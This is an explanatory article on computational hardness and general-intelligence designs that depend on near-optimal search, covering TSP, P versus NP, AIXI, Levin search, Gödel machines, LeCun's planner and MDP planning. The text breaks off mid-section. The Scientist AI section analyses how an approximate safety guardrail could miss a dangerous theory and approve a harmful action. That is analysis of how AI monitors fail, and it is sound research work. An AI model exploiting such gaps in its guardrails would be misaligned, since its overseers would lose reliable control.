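# Computational hardness and designs for general intelligence that rely on near-optimal search

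## What near-optimal search is and why hardness might matter

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Some designs for such a machine rely on search. The machine scores the plans open to it, the beliefs that would fit its evidence, or the programs it could run, and acts on the best. The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that plans optimally over all computable environments. Less demanding designs use near-optimal search, which looks for a plan, belief or program whose value is within a stated distance of the best. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, bears on these designs because many of the search problems involved are hard in a precise sense. Since the early 1970s, some computer scientists have argued that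 this hardness limits what artificial intelligence can do.

### A delivery robot and its stops

A robot must leave its depot, visit every stop on a list once, and return by the shortest route. This is the travelling salesman problem. A particular map and list of stops is an *instance* of the problem, which consists of infinitely many such instances.

The obvious method is to measure every possible round. If there are *n* places, counting the depot, the robot can visit the others in (*n* − 1)! orders. Each round has the same length in both directions, which leaves (*n* − 1)!/2 rounds to compare. That is 181,440 rounds for 10 places, about 6 × 10^16 for 20 and about 4 × 10^30 for 30. A computer that measured a billion rounds a second would take a fraction of a millisecond for 10 places, about two years for 20 and about 140 trillion years for 30.

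Numbers like these show that one method is hopeless, but they don't prove that the problem is. In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method. Suppose the robot has visited the bakery, the school and the clinic, and is now at the clinic. The rest of its day depends on which stops it has visited and where it is, not on whether it went to the bakery or the school first. The planner can therefore keep the shorter of the two orders and discard all full rounds that begin with the longer one, without examining them.

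The algorithm applies this trick everywhere. It keeps a table with an entry *D*(*S*, *c*) for each set of stops *S* and each stop *c* in that set: the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits exactly the stops in *S* and ends at *c*. When *S* has more than one stop, the entry is

*D*(*S*, *c*) = the smallest value, over the other stops *b* in *S*, of *D*(*S* without *c*, *b*) + distance(*b*, *c*).

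The computer fills in the small sets first, and at the end it adds the leg home and takes the minimum. According to MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm*, there are about *n* × 2^*n* entries, and the computer compares at most *n* predecessors for each, so the total is about *n*² × 2^*n* steps. For 30 places that is about 10^12 steps, or a quarter of an hour on the same computer.

The method needs a lot of memory (about 3 × 10^10 entries for 30 places), and researchers are still working on the tradeoff between memory and running time. *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) gives an algorithm whose memory grows only as about 1.41^*n*, but its running time grows as about 2.62^*n*. According to *TSP Escapes the $O(2^n n^2)$ Curse* (2024), nobody had improved on the original method's running time in sixty years, until that paper sped it up by recasting the recursion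 as a kind of matrix product. All these methods still take exponential time. With 60 places, the Held–Karp table takes about 4 × 10^21 steps, which is more than a hundred thousand years at a billion steps a second.

So a large number of candidates is little evidence that a search problem is hard. The number of routes between two junctions on a road map can also grow exponentially with the size of the map, yet a navigation app finds the shortest one in moments, using a method whose running time grows slowly. Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of yet, which is much more difficult than counting candidates.

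### Measuring difficulty

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time on every instance is bounded by some fixed power of the instance's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Doubling the size makes an *n*³ algorithm take eight times as long, whereas going from 30 places to 60 multiplies the work of Held–Karp by about four billion. A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time, and *intractable* otherwise.

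The line between polynomial and exponential time is a convention, and it doesn't always match which algorithm is faster in practice. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^*n* steps would in practice beat one taking *n*^10,000. He defends the convention partly on the empirical ground that such algorithms rarely turn up. He also gives mathematical reasons. Which side of the line a problem falls on hardly depends on the details of the machine, and a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

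Theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them, such as time and memory, grow with the size of the problem. The examples below therefore allow boards and grids of any size.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | Is this whole number prime? |
| NP | yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, extra information that lets someone check it in polynomial time | Does this Sudoku grid have a solution? |
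| NP-hard | at least as hard as every problem in NP | What is the robot's shortest round? |
| PSPACE | problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time | Which player can force a win from this position in the board game Hex? |
| EXP | problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time | Can White force a win from this chess position, with no limit on the number of moves? |
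| Undecidable | no algorithm solves every instance, however long it runs | Will this program ever stop? |

A problem's known complexity class can change as people learn more. Primality testing was known to be in NP from the mid-1970s, but three computer scientists in Kanpur did not find the algorithm that put it in P until 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

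The definition of NP treats "yes" and "no" answers differently, which matters for search. If the question is whether the robot has a round of at most 40 kilometres, a round of 39 kilometres proves the "yes", and adding up the distances is enough to check it. A "no" has no such obvious proof, because it is a claim about every possible round. This yes-or-no version of the routing problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Answering it quickly would nearly solve the original problem, since a planner could then lower the distance limit step by step until it found the shortest length. PSPACE and EXP have their own hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete and EXP-complete, which include the Hex and chess problems in the table.

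Each class in the chain P, NP, PSPACE, EXP contains the one before it. Theorists believe that all four classes differ, but they have proved only that P and EXP do, which is enough to show that chess on an *n* × *n* board has no polynomial-time algorithm. No such proof exists for the robot's round, which would be tractable if P equalled NP. Whether P equals NP is the best-known open question in the field, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from December 2026, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume in their work that the two classes differ. NP-hard problems are therefore intractable if P and NP differ, whereas generalised chess and undecidable problems are intractable either way.

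### 3-SAT, and what a reduction shows

Most hardness proofs start from a puzzle about switches. In 3-SAT each switch is on or off, each condition (a *clause*) mentions three switches, and the question is whether some setting satisfies all the clauses together. Take three switches *x*, *y* and *z* and the formula

(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or *z*).

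The setting with *x* on, *y* off and *z* on works because *x* satisfies the first clause, "not *y*" the second and *z* the third. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible settings, so five work. With 300 switches there are about 2 × 10^90 settings, and the clauses overlap in ways that are hard to untangle. Having three switches per clause is essential, because if every clause mentions only two, the problem is 2-SAT, which is in P.

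The Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, established that satisfiability with clauses of any length is NP-complete, and it follows that 3-SAT is too. Such results rely on a *reduction*, a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer.

Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a planning problem in which a robot must cross a building. The robot first passes through one room for each variable in the formula. Each room has two one-way exits, and the robot picks up that variable's "true" key if it leaves by the first and its "false" key if it leaves by the second. It can never go back. It must then pass through a row of locked doors, one for each clause, and each door opens to any of three keys, the ones that match the three parts of its clause. The robot can reach the far end exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the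 formula. The building is about as large as the formula and takes little time to design, so a planner that could quickly decide, for every such building, whether the robot can get through would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

Translating 3-SAT into planning shows that planning is at least as hard as 3-SAT, whereas the reverse translation would show only that planning is no harder than 3-SAT. The hard instances in the proof are buildings that encode formulas that are hard to solve, and the proof leaves open whether offices and warehouses resemble them.

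In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Outside researchers had not yet verified the proofs when NDTV published *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

### What worst-case hardness leaves out

NP-hardness is a form of *worst-case hardness*. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but NP-hardness alone does not determine how common those instances are.

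The gap between guaranteed time bounds and practical performance can be very wide. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, with a length of 855,597 units. Eurasia Review reports that by June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which made Helsgaun's near-optimal in the strict sense, within a hundredth of one per cent of the best, and that in May 2004 they proved it optimal, after computation worth about 85 years on a single machine. Filling the Held–Karp table for 24,978 places would take a number of steps with more than 7,500 digits. UC Irvine's *Exact TSP algorithm*, a set of lecture notes, says that practical methods without guaranteed time bounds can beat those that have them, and lists the gap between theory and practice as a big open problem. The Swedish tour is a single instance of the travelling salesman problem,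 with places located where Swedes happened to settle, so solving it does not show that the problem is tractable.

The theory also leaves out actual sizes. The theorem about chess applies to boards that grow without limit, so it has no direct consequence for the ordinary 64-square board. For any single instance, there is a fast program that prints the right answer, so "hard instance" only makes sense relative to a method or to a family of instances that keeps growing. Constant factors are left out too, so an algorithm that takes a trillion times *n*² steps counts as fast. That is one reason why, as Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out, even a proof that P equals NP might not supply a method quick enough to use.

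Aaronson takes these complaints seriously but thinks they are overstated. Complexity theorists also study average-case hardness, and nearly all of them believe that some NP problems are hard on typical instances as well as on the worst ones. Modern cryptography depends on such problems existing. No one knows whether any NP-complete problem is provably as hard on random instances as on its worst ones. Aaronson argues that anyone who wants to set a hardness result aside should explain which of its assumptions fails in the case at hand. That seems fair, and it requires the assumptions to be stated explicitly.

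### The hardness argument

Applied to designs for general intelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. The design needs optimal or near-optimal solutions to some problem X.
2. X is intractable.
3. A general agent meets the hard instances of X.
4. On those instances, no approximate or heuristic method gives good enough answers reliably.

Therefore the design cannot deliver what its designers promise.

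"Hard instances" are those that the available exact methods cannot solve in the time the agent has. An approximate method has an approximation guarantee, a proved bound on how far its answer can fall below the best. A heuristic often gives good answers but has no useful proved bound on the instances at issue. A method works "reliably" if there is a justified limit on how often, and how badly, it fails on the instances the agent will meet.

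Read this way, the argument is valid. By premise 3, the agent sooner or later faces hard instances of X, and by premise 1, it then needs solutions that are at least close to the best. Premise 2 rules out an exact algorithm that is fast on every instance, and premise 4 rules out finding such solutions by approximate or heuristic methods. The agent therefore lacks the solutions its design depends on.

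James Lighthill made an early version of this argument in 1973, when he warned that a "combinatorial explosion" would cancel the gains from faster computers. A year later, Michael Rabin expressed the concern mathematically in "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence". His main example was the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in that language is true, but Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that any such algorithm must take more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps for some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive constant.

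Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) makes a recent version of this argument for mathematics. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of the subject, that the general problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof is undecidable (or, in weaker systems, still intractable), and that buildable computers therefore cannot handle arbitrary instances of it. They conclude that artificial intelligence will not make the work substantially easier. They acknowledge, however, that the questions mathematicians care about may be easier than the worst case. In 2024 they knew of no high-profile open question that had been settled by computer, and they wrote that such a case would be highly relevant. Two years later Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had unveiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of Dean and Naibo's own examples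 of an open question, produced with the help of the AI model Claude. If that proof stands, the general problem remains undecidable, but its difficulty looks like much weaker evidence that the questions people actually ask are also difficult.

The four-premise version states that inference separately as premise 3, and premise 4 addresses the hope that something short of exact search will do. Rejecting any one premise blocks the conclusion, as the robot shows. Premise 1 is false if the owner only wants every parcel delivered by five o'clock and many mediocre rounds achieve that. Premise 2 fails if all the stops lie along one straight road, because the best round is then to drive to each end and come back, and the robot's actual problem is in P. Premise 3 fails if the town is ordinary and unlike a map built to encode a hard formula, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Finally, the robot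 might use a heuristic that its makers can show is within one per cent of the shortest round on all but one day in a thousand. An owner who can live with that has no reason to accept premise 4.

None of these replies shows that the robot works, since a design can fail for reasons unrelated to complexity. Even a sound argument from hardness would rule out only designs that need near-optimal answers to X, not general intelligence as such, because a machine could be very capable without those answers.

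## Designs for general intelligence that depend on search

Premise 1 of the hardness argument is that a design needs optimal or near-optimal answers to some problem. Many proposals for general intelligence mention an optimum, but few need to reach it. Sometimes the optimum is a *yardstick*, an ideal that nobody means to compute but that helps people define or compare real systems. Intractability doesn't make it less useful for this purpose. Sometimes the optimum is a *direction*, meaning that better answers are welcome but nothing else depends on how close they come to the best. Intractability may then slow progress. Sometimes the optimum supports a *guarantee*, because the designers infer that the system will be capable or safe from the claim that its answers are optimal or nearly so. Intractability can destroy this guarantee, because the inference doesn't apply to a machine whose answers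 fall short of that standard.

### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. The agent doesn't know its environment and assumes only that some computer program generates it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line:

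*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The rule is easiest to read from the right.

- *U* is a universal computer and *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum covers every program that would answer the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with exactly these observations and rewards, including the ones AIXI has already received.
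- ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) favours short programs. Each extra bit halves the weight.
- *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating sums and maxima are an *expectimax* search. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. The outermost one, arg max, returns the action instead of its value.

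Suppose a robot that follows this rule must choose between a bridge and a detour. The detour is worth 7 for certain, while the bridge is worth 10 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Two programs fit everything the robot has seen: a 20-bit program in which the bridge is open and a 23-bit program in which it is closed. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the bridge has an expected value of 10 × 8/9, or about 8.9, and the robot heads for it. If the second program had only 21 bits, the ratio would be 2 to 1, the bridge's expected value would be about 6.7, and the robot would take the detour. If the robot reaches the bridge and finds it closed, the "open" program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns.

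The example leaves out infinitely many longer programs that also fit the history. AIXI has to include them all, and no algorithm can compute the resulting sum exactly. The expectimax search would take a lot of computation even without that problem. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, looking ten cycles ahead means following 10^20 branches.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls incomputability the major drawback of his AIXI model. His theory measures efficiency by the number of cycles an agent needs to learn, and excludes computing time. He illustrates the difference with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme that an eavesdropper could break by finding the prime factors of a very large public number. A short program can describe the slow procedure of finding the factors and decrypting the message, so AIXI has very little to learn before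 it can read encrypted messages. Hutter adds that the travelling salesman problem is easy for AIXI in the same sense, although AIXI has no computational shortcut for either problem.

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI would not be the best agent in every environment. Hutter describes two worlds in which the agent's first action decides everything. In one, action 0 leads to full reward forever and action 1 to none, and in the other the reverse is true. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must fail in one of them. AIXI is optimal in a narrower sense, described by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*. No agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights. Most stronger claims have failed or remain unproved. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter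 that if total reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, no agent that chooses without randomness, as AIXI does, eventually comes within any fixed distance smaller than 1/4 of the best achievable value in every environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across such a vast range of environments.

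AIXI is therefore mainly a yardstick. Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" and a gold standard at which practical programs should aim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, and it also presents its ideal as a possible gold standard. Premise 1 is false of a theory used this way, because nobody proposes to run the ideal agent. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately give engineers a recipe for a combustion engine.

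AIXI is an awkward yardstick, though, because the intelligence score it maximises is incomputable, so no one can measure exactly how far a real system falls short. It may also be the wrong ideal for a limited machine. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent inside its environment always has less capacity than the environment, and does best to keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Another response to this problem is bounded optimality, which takes as its ideal the best program that a given machine can run.

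Researchers also treat AIXI as an ideal to approximate. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the full expectimax search with sampled tree search, and Hutter reports that the resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned simple games without being told the rules. Some approximations provably improve with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. This is a serious practical problem for reaching general intelligence this way, but it doesn't contradict what researchers claim for the approximations, since they don't claim near-optimal performance at any particular amount of computing time.

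### Levin search and AIXItl

A guarantee is harder to defend than an ideal, because someone has to supply the computation it requires. The simplest example is *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems where a computer can recognise a correct answer. It tries all programs, giving short ones more time. In round *i* it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ *i* for 2^(*i* − ℓ) steps and checks any answer that comes out. No program is the beginning of another, so round *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps in total. If some program of length ℓ finds and checks an answer in *t* steps, Levin search finds an answer in at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × *t* steps.

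For a 20-bit program that takes a thousand steps, 2^ℓ × *t* is about a billion, so a computer that runs a billion steps a second needs about a second. For a 100-bit program that takes the same number of steps, it needs about 4 × 10^16 years. But for any particular program, the factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. So if 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, Levin search already finds satisfying settings in polynomial time, though perhaps with an enormous constant factor. Practical use depends on starting with short programs or reusing earlier solutions. According to Hutter, the first practical implementation of universal search was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

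Levin search needs a test for correct answers. An agent choosing its next action has no such test, because the action's value depends on the rest of the agent's life. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, uses proofs instead. It considers programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.

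1. Before the first cycle, it goes through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps a program only if one of these proves that the program never claims more reward than AIXI's own formula would give it.
2. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs and stops any that exceed *t* steps.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim, receives the environment's response and starts the next cycle.

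A high claim is meaningful because programs may not overclaim. Hutter proves that AIXItl's claims are always at least as high as those of any program that meets the limits on length, time and proof, which he calls being effectively at least as intelligent. AIXItl can still pass over a program that acts brilliantly but cannot justify a high claim. Hutter doubts that acting well and justifying those actions are completely separate abilities in sophisticated programs, but he concedes that a justification may be hard to turn into a provable estimate of reward.

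The computation time per cycle is of order *t* × 2^*l*. If programs are limited to 100 bits, about the length of "Hello, world" stored as ordinary text, 2^*l* is about 1.3 × 10^30. If each program gets a billion steps, a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 4 × 10^22 years to choose one action. The preliminary search through proofs takes even longer, on the order of 10^307 steps if proofs may be as long as 1,000 bits, and Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. He calls the factor 2^*l* unreasonably large and says that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

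These figures are for one algorithm, and Hutter's theorem doesn't show that every method with the same guarantee needs as much computation. He thinks removing the factor 2^*l* without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. Another of his constructions removes it but adds a fixed amount of computation that is even larger. For AIXItl itself, premise 1 holds. An engineer could save time by running only a sample of promising programs, but the theorem would no longer cover the programs left out, and one of those might have been far better.

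Removing explicit planning doesn't remove the difficulty either. Kim and Lee describe an agent, AIQI, that never simulates its environment. It predicts the total future reward of each available action directly and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. They prove that, for any chosen margin, AIQI with suitable settings eventually stays within that margin of the best possible agent. The proof assumes that the agent's collection of candidate predictors already contains the right one, which is demanding because the right one depends on the agent's own behavior. Kim and Lee show how to meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers certain questions about programs that can consult the same device. AIQI doesn't search over future actions, but it still has to weigh a vast class of predictors, and the theorem doesn't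 bound how long it takes to succeed.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and improves it. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. The initial solver is typically sub-optimal, according to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). While the solver runs, a second program, based on a variant of Levin search, looks for proofs. *The New AI* explains that the proofs start from axioms describing the machine's hardware, the goal it should maximise and the computing resources each instruction uses.

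Suppose the proof searcher finds a faster planning routine. Before switching to it, the machine must prove that switching now has higher expected value than continuing to look for other rewrites, not just that the new routine beats the old one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, since the machine has already ruled out waiting for something better.

"Globally optimal" here means that switching was the right choice given the axioms and the goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new code is the best program for the machine, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful. Provability is undecidable in general, and useful statements about how a complicated program will do in an uncertain world may have very long proofs or none. If the search finds nothing, the machine keeps running its mediocre initial solver, which is consistent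 with the theorem.

The hardness argument therefore applies to the claim that the Gödel machine will become generally intelligent within a reasonable time, which requires that proofs of large improvements exist and that the searcher can find them in time. It does not affect Schmidhuber's theorem about rewrites, which covers only rewrites the machine has already proved useful. A designer could relax the proof requirement and accept rewrites that do well in tests. The machine might then improve much sooner, but it could also make itself worse, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

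### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, set out a design that is closer to current engineering in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how a state of the world will change after an action. To act, it looks for a sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that makes the total predicted cost

*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₜ)

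as small as possible, where each state *s* is the model's prediction from the previous state and action, and *C* measures how undesirable a state is. For a delivery robot, the cost might combine lateness, battery use and the risk of a collision.

Formally, this is a search for a minimum. LeCun suggests following the slope of the cost function where the model is smooth enough, and using other search methods, such as tree search, where it isn't. He also proposes training a fast reactive policy on the planner's results, so that the agent doesn't have to plan familiar actions from scratch. The proposal includes no proved bound on how far a plan can be from the best plan, and LeCun's case for the architecture doesn't depend on such a bound.

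The implementations use heuristic search. V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, includes a version that controls a robot arm. Its planner samples random actions, predicts their results and compares these with an image of the goal. It keeps the best candidates, samples new ones near them and repeats, then carries out one action and plans again. With 800 samples in each of ten rounds, it took about 16 seconds per action. LeWorldModel (2026), from a group that includes LeCun, also searches through predicted states but uses a much smaller model, so each prediction takes less compute. Both planners search for better actions but don't need to find the best one, because a grasp slightly slower than the best possible one still succeeds.

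LeCun has also argued that designers could make such agents safe by building guardrails into the cost function, for example a very high cost for hitting a person. Computational hardness is a secondary worry for this design, because the guardrail doesn't need a near-optimal plan. The robot can check the predicted cost of whatever plan it has found, and stand still if the cost is too high. But the guardrail does need an accurate model and a cost function that captures the danger. If the model is wrong, more thorough search could make things worse, because the planner is more likely to find a plan that has a low predicted cost only because of an error in the predictions.

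### Language models that search before they answer

Many language models now use extra computing time on each question. They may write a long chain of reasoning, generate several answers and choose the most common one, or search a tree of partial solutions, using a program to score them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a search for the highest-scoring answer 1,000 fragments long would have about 10^4,699 candidates.

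These systems don't need to find the best of those texts. A user who wants a program, for example, is content with any that works. If a model solves a programming task on 5 per cent of its attempts, the attempts are independent and a reliable test identifies correct programs, then 50 attempts give about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. Premise 1 is false of this kind of search, which is only expected to give better answers with more computation.

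Genewein and colleagues see a connection with AIXI. They regard a model trained to predict a huge body of text as a rough and limited approximation to universal prediction, and say that adding search at run time would supply AIXI's planning component. They call it an open question how far present systems fit this picture. They also deny that more search is enough, since giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems. The gains come from better knowledge of where to look. They also mention the gap between worst-case limits and practical performance, which bears on premises 3 and 4, but the argument already fails at premise 1 for systems that only seek improvement.

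Premise 1 can still apply because of how people use such a system. Suppose a company asks a model to search its software for security holes. Any hole the model finds is useful, even if it isn't the worst one, and an engineer can confirm it. But if the model finds nothing and the company announces that the software is secure, the company is relying on a claim about every possible attack. The model is the same in both cases, but only a proof or a nearly exhaustive search could support the announcement.

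### Scientist AI

The same shift from direction to guarantee matters more for *Scientist AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One part of it generates theories about the world, and another answers questions by taking those theories into account along with their uncertainty. The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule, which gives each theory the weight

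*P*(theory | data) = *P*(data | theory) × *P*(theory) / *P*(data).

The system then averages the theories' predictions using these weights, which together form the *posterior*. The denominator, *P*(data), is hard to compute because it is a sum over every theory under consideration. Bengio and colleagues accept that exact calculation is intractable. They propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens during training and answering each question takes little. They argue that the correct probabilities are the optimum of the training objective, and that the network's answers will therefore converge to them as computing power grows.

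Premise 1 does not undermine the proposal as a research direction, because a system whose probabilities get steadily more accurate could be very useful to scientists long before they are exact. But Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the estimate is too high, so the safety case for this use depends partly on how good the approximation is.

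A small example shows what can go wrong. Three theories fit the data about a proposed chemical process:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of an accident if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The overall chance of an accident is 1.08 per cent, and most of it comes from theory C. If the network never finds C and divides the weight between A and B, which together hold 99 per cent of the posterior, its estimate falls to about 0.18 per cent. A guardrail that blocks anything above half a per cent would then allow a process that it would have stopped if the network had found C.

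*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) anticipated a related problem. Instead of relying on the average, it derives bounds on harm by looking for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. This would pick out theory C if the search reached it. But the bound depends explicitly on solving a maximisation problem over theories, and a search that stopped at B would put the worst plausible chance of an accident at 1 per cent. The more cautious rule therefore depends even more on near-optimal search. The paper leaves the step from its theorems to practical guardrails as an open problem.

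Even if the claim about convergence is true, the problem may still be intractable, because an approximation can converge to the right answer and still need exponential time to get close. The claim also doesn't bound the error on the question at hand with today's computers. The guardrail needs such a bound, and in particular a bound on the chance that the network has missed a dangerous theory.

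## How hard planning and inference are in the worst case

Premise 2 of the hardness argument is that the design's search problem is intractable. Whether this is true depends on exactly what the planner receives as input and what it has to return. A small change to either can turn a problem that a laptop solves in a second into one that no algorithm can solve.

### Planning with a complete list of states

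A *Markov decision process* is a model of planning in which actions have uncertain results but the agent always sees the current state. An instance lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from each state to each other state, and the reward for each action in each state. The problem is to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward over *T* steps.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives an example about building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. The planner can find the best three actions by working backwards.

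- With one action left, building is best. It succeeds with probability 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without.
- With two actions left and no moat, digging first gives the average of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 3/8. Building at once gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, which is better. With a moat, building gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 11/16.
- With three actions left and no moat, digging first gives the average of 11/16 and 7/16, which is 36/64. Building at once gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 7/16 = 37/64.

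So the best policy, by a narrow margin, is never to dig. The more natural plan of digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 7/16.

The same method works for any instance. If *V*ₖ(*s*) is the best expected reward from state *s* with *k* steps left, then

*V*ₖ(*s*) = the largest value, over actions *a*, of reward(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum covers all the next states *s*′. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that polynomial-time methods also exist for processes that run forever, whether later rewards count for less or the aim is the highest average reward. They prove that all these versions are P-complete, or among the hardest problems in P, so highly parallel computers probably can't speed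 them up dramatically. Premise 2 is false of all of them.

### Planning from a compact description

A practical description of a warehouse lists facts, such as "door 3 is open" or "parcel 17 is on the shelf", and the facts that each action needs and changes, rather than every possible state. With *n* yes-or-no facts there are 2^*n* states, so 100 facts give about 1.3 × 10^30. Working backwards still takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number is now exponential in the length of the description. Tractability is defined relative to the length of the planner's input, so working backwards is not tractable for descriptions of this kind.

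A compact description doesn't always make planning hard. If the 100 facts are 100 lights, each with its own switch, the planner can deal with the lights one at a time. Premise 2 is about whether a single algorithm can exploit whatever structure each description has.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, answered this for a very simple kind of planning, named after an early planning system. The agent knows the whole state, and every action has a certain result. An instance consists of:

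- a finite set of facts, with a list of those that are true at the start;
- a finite set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true or false) and effects (facts that it makes true or false);
- a goal, which is a list of facts that must be true or false at the end.

Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The problem is this hard even when the plan doesn't have to be the shortest or close to it.

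### Turning a formula into a planning problem

One of Bylander's proofs turns a 3-SAT formula into a planning problem, much as the first section did with keys and locked doors. Take the formula from that section:

(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or *z*).

The planning problem has nine facts, all false at the start. Six record choices: *x*-on, *x*-off, *y*-on, *y*-off, *z*-on and *z*-off. The other three, *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃, each record that a clause is satisfied, and the goal is to make all three true.

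Six actions make the choices. One makes *x*-on true if *x*-off is false, another makes *x*-off true if *x*-on is false, and *y* and *z* have matching pairs. Nine more actions satisfy the clauses. Each needs one fact and makes one goal fact true:

| Goal fact | Facts that allow an action to make it true |
|---|---|
| *C*₁ | *x*-on, *y*-on or *z*-off |
| *C*₂ | *x*-off, *y*-off or *z*-on |
| *C*₃ | *x*-off, *y*-on or *z*-on |

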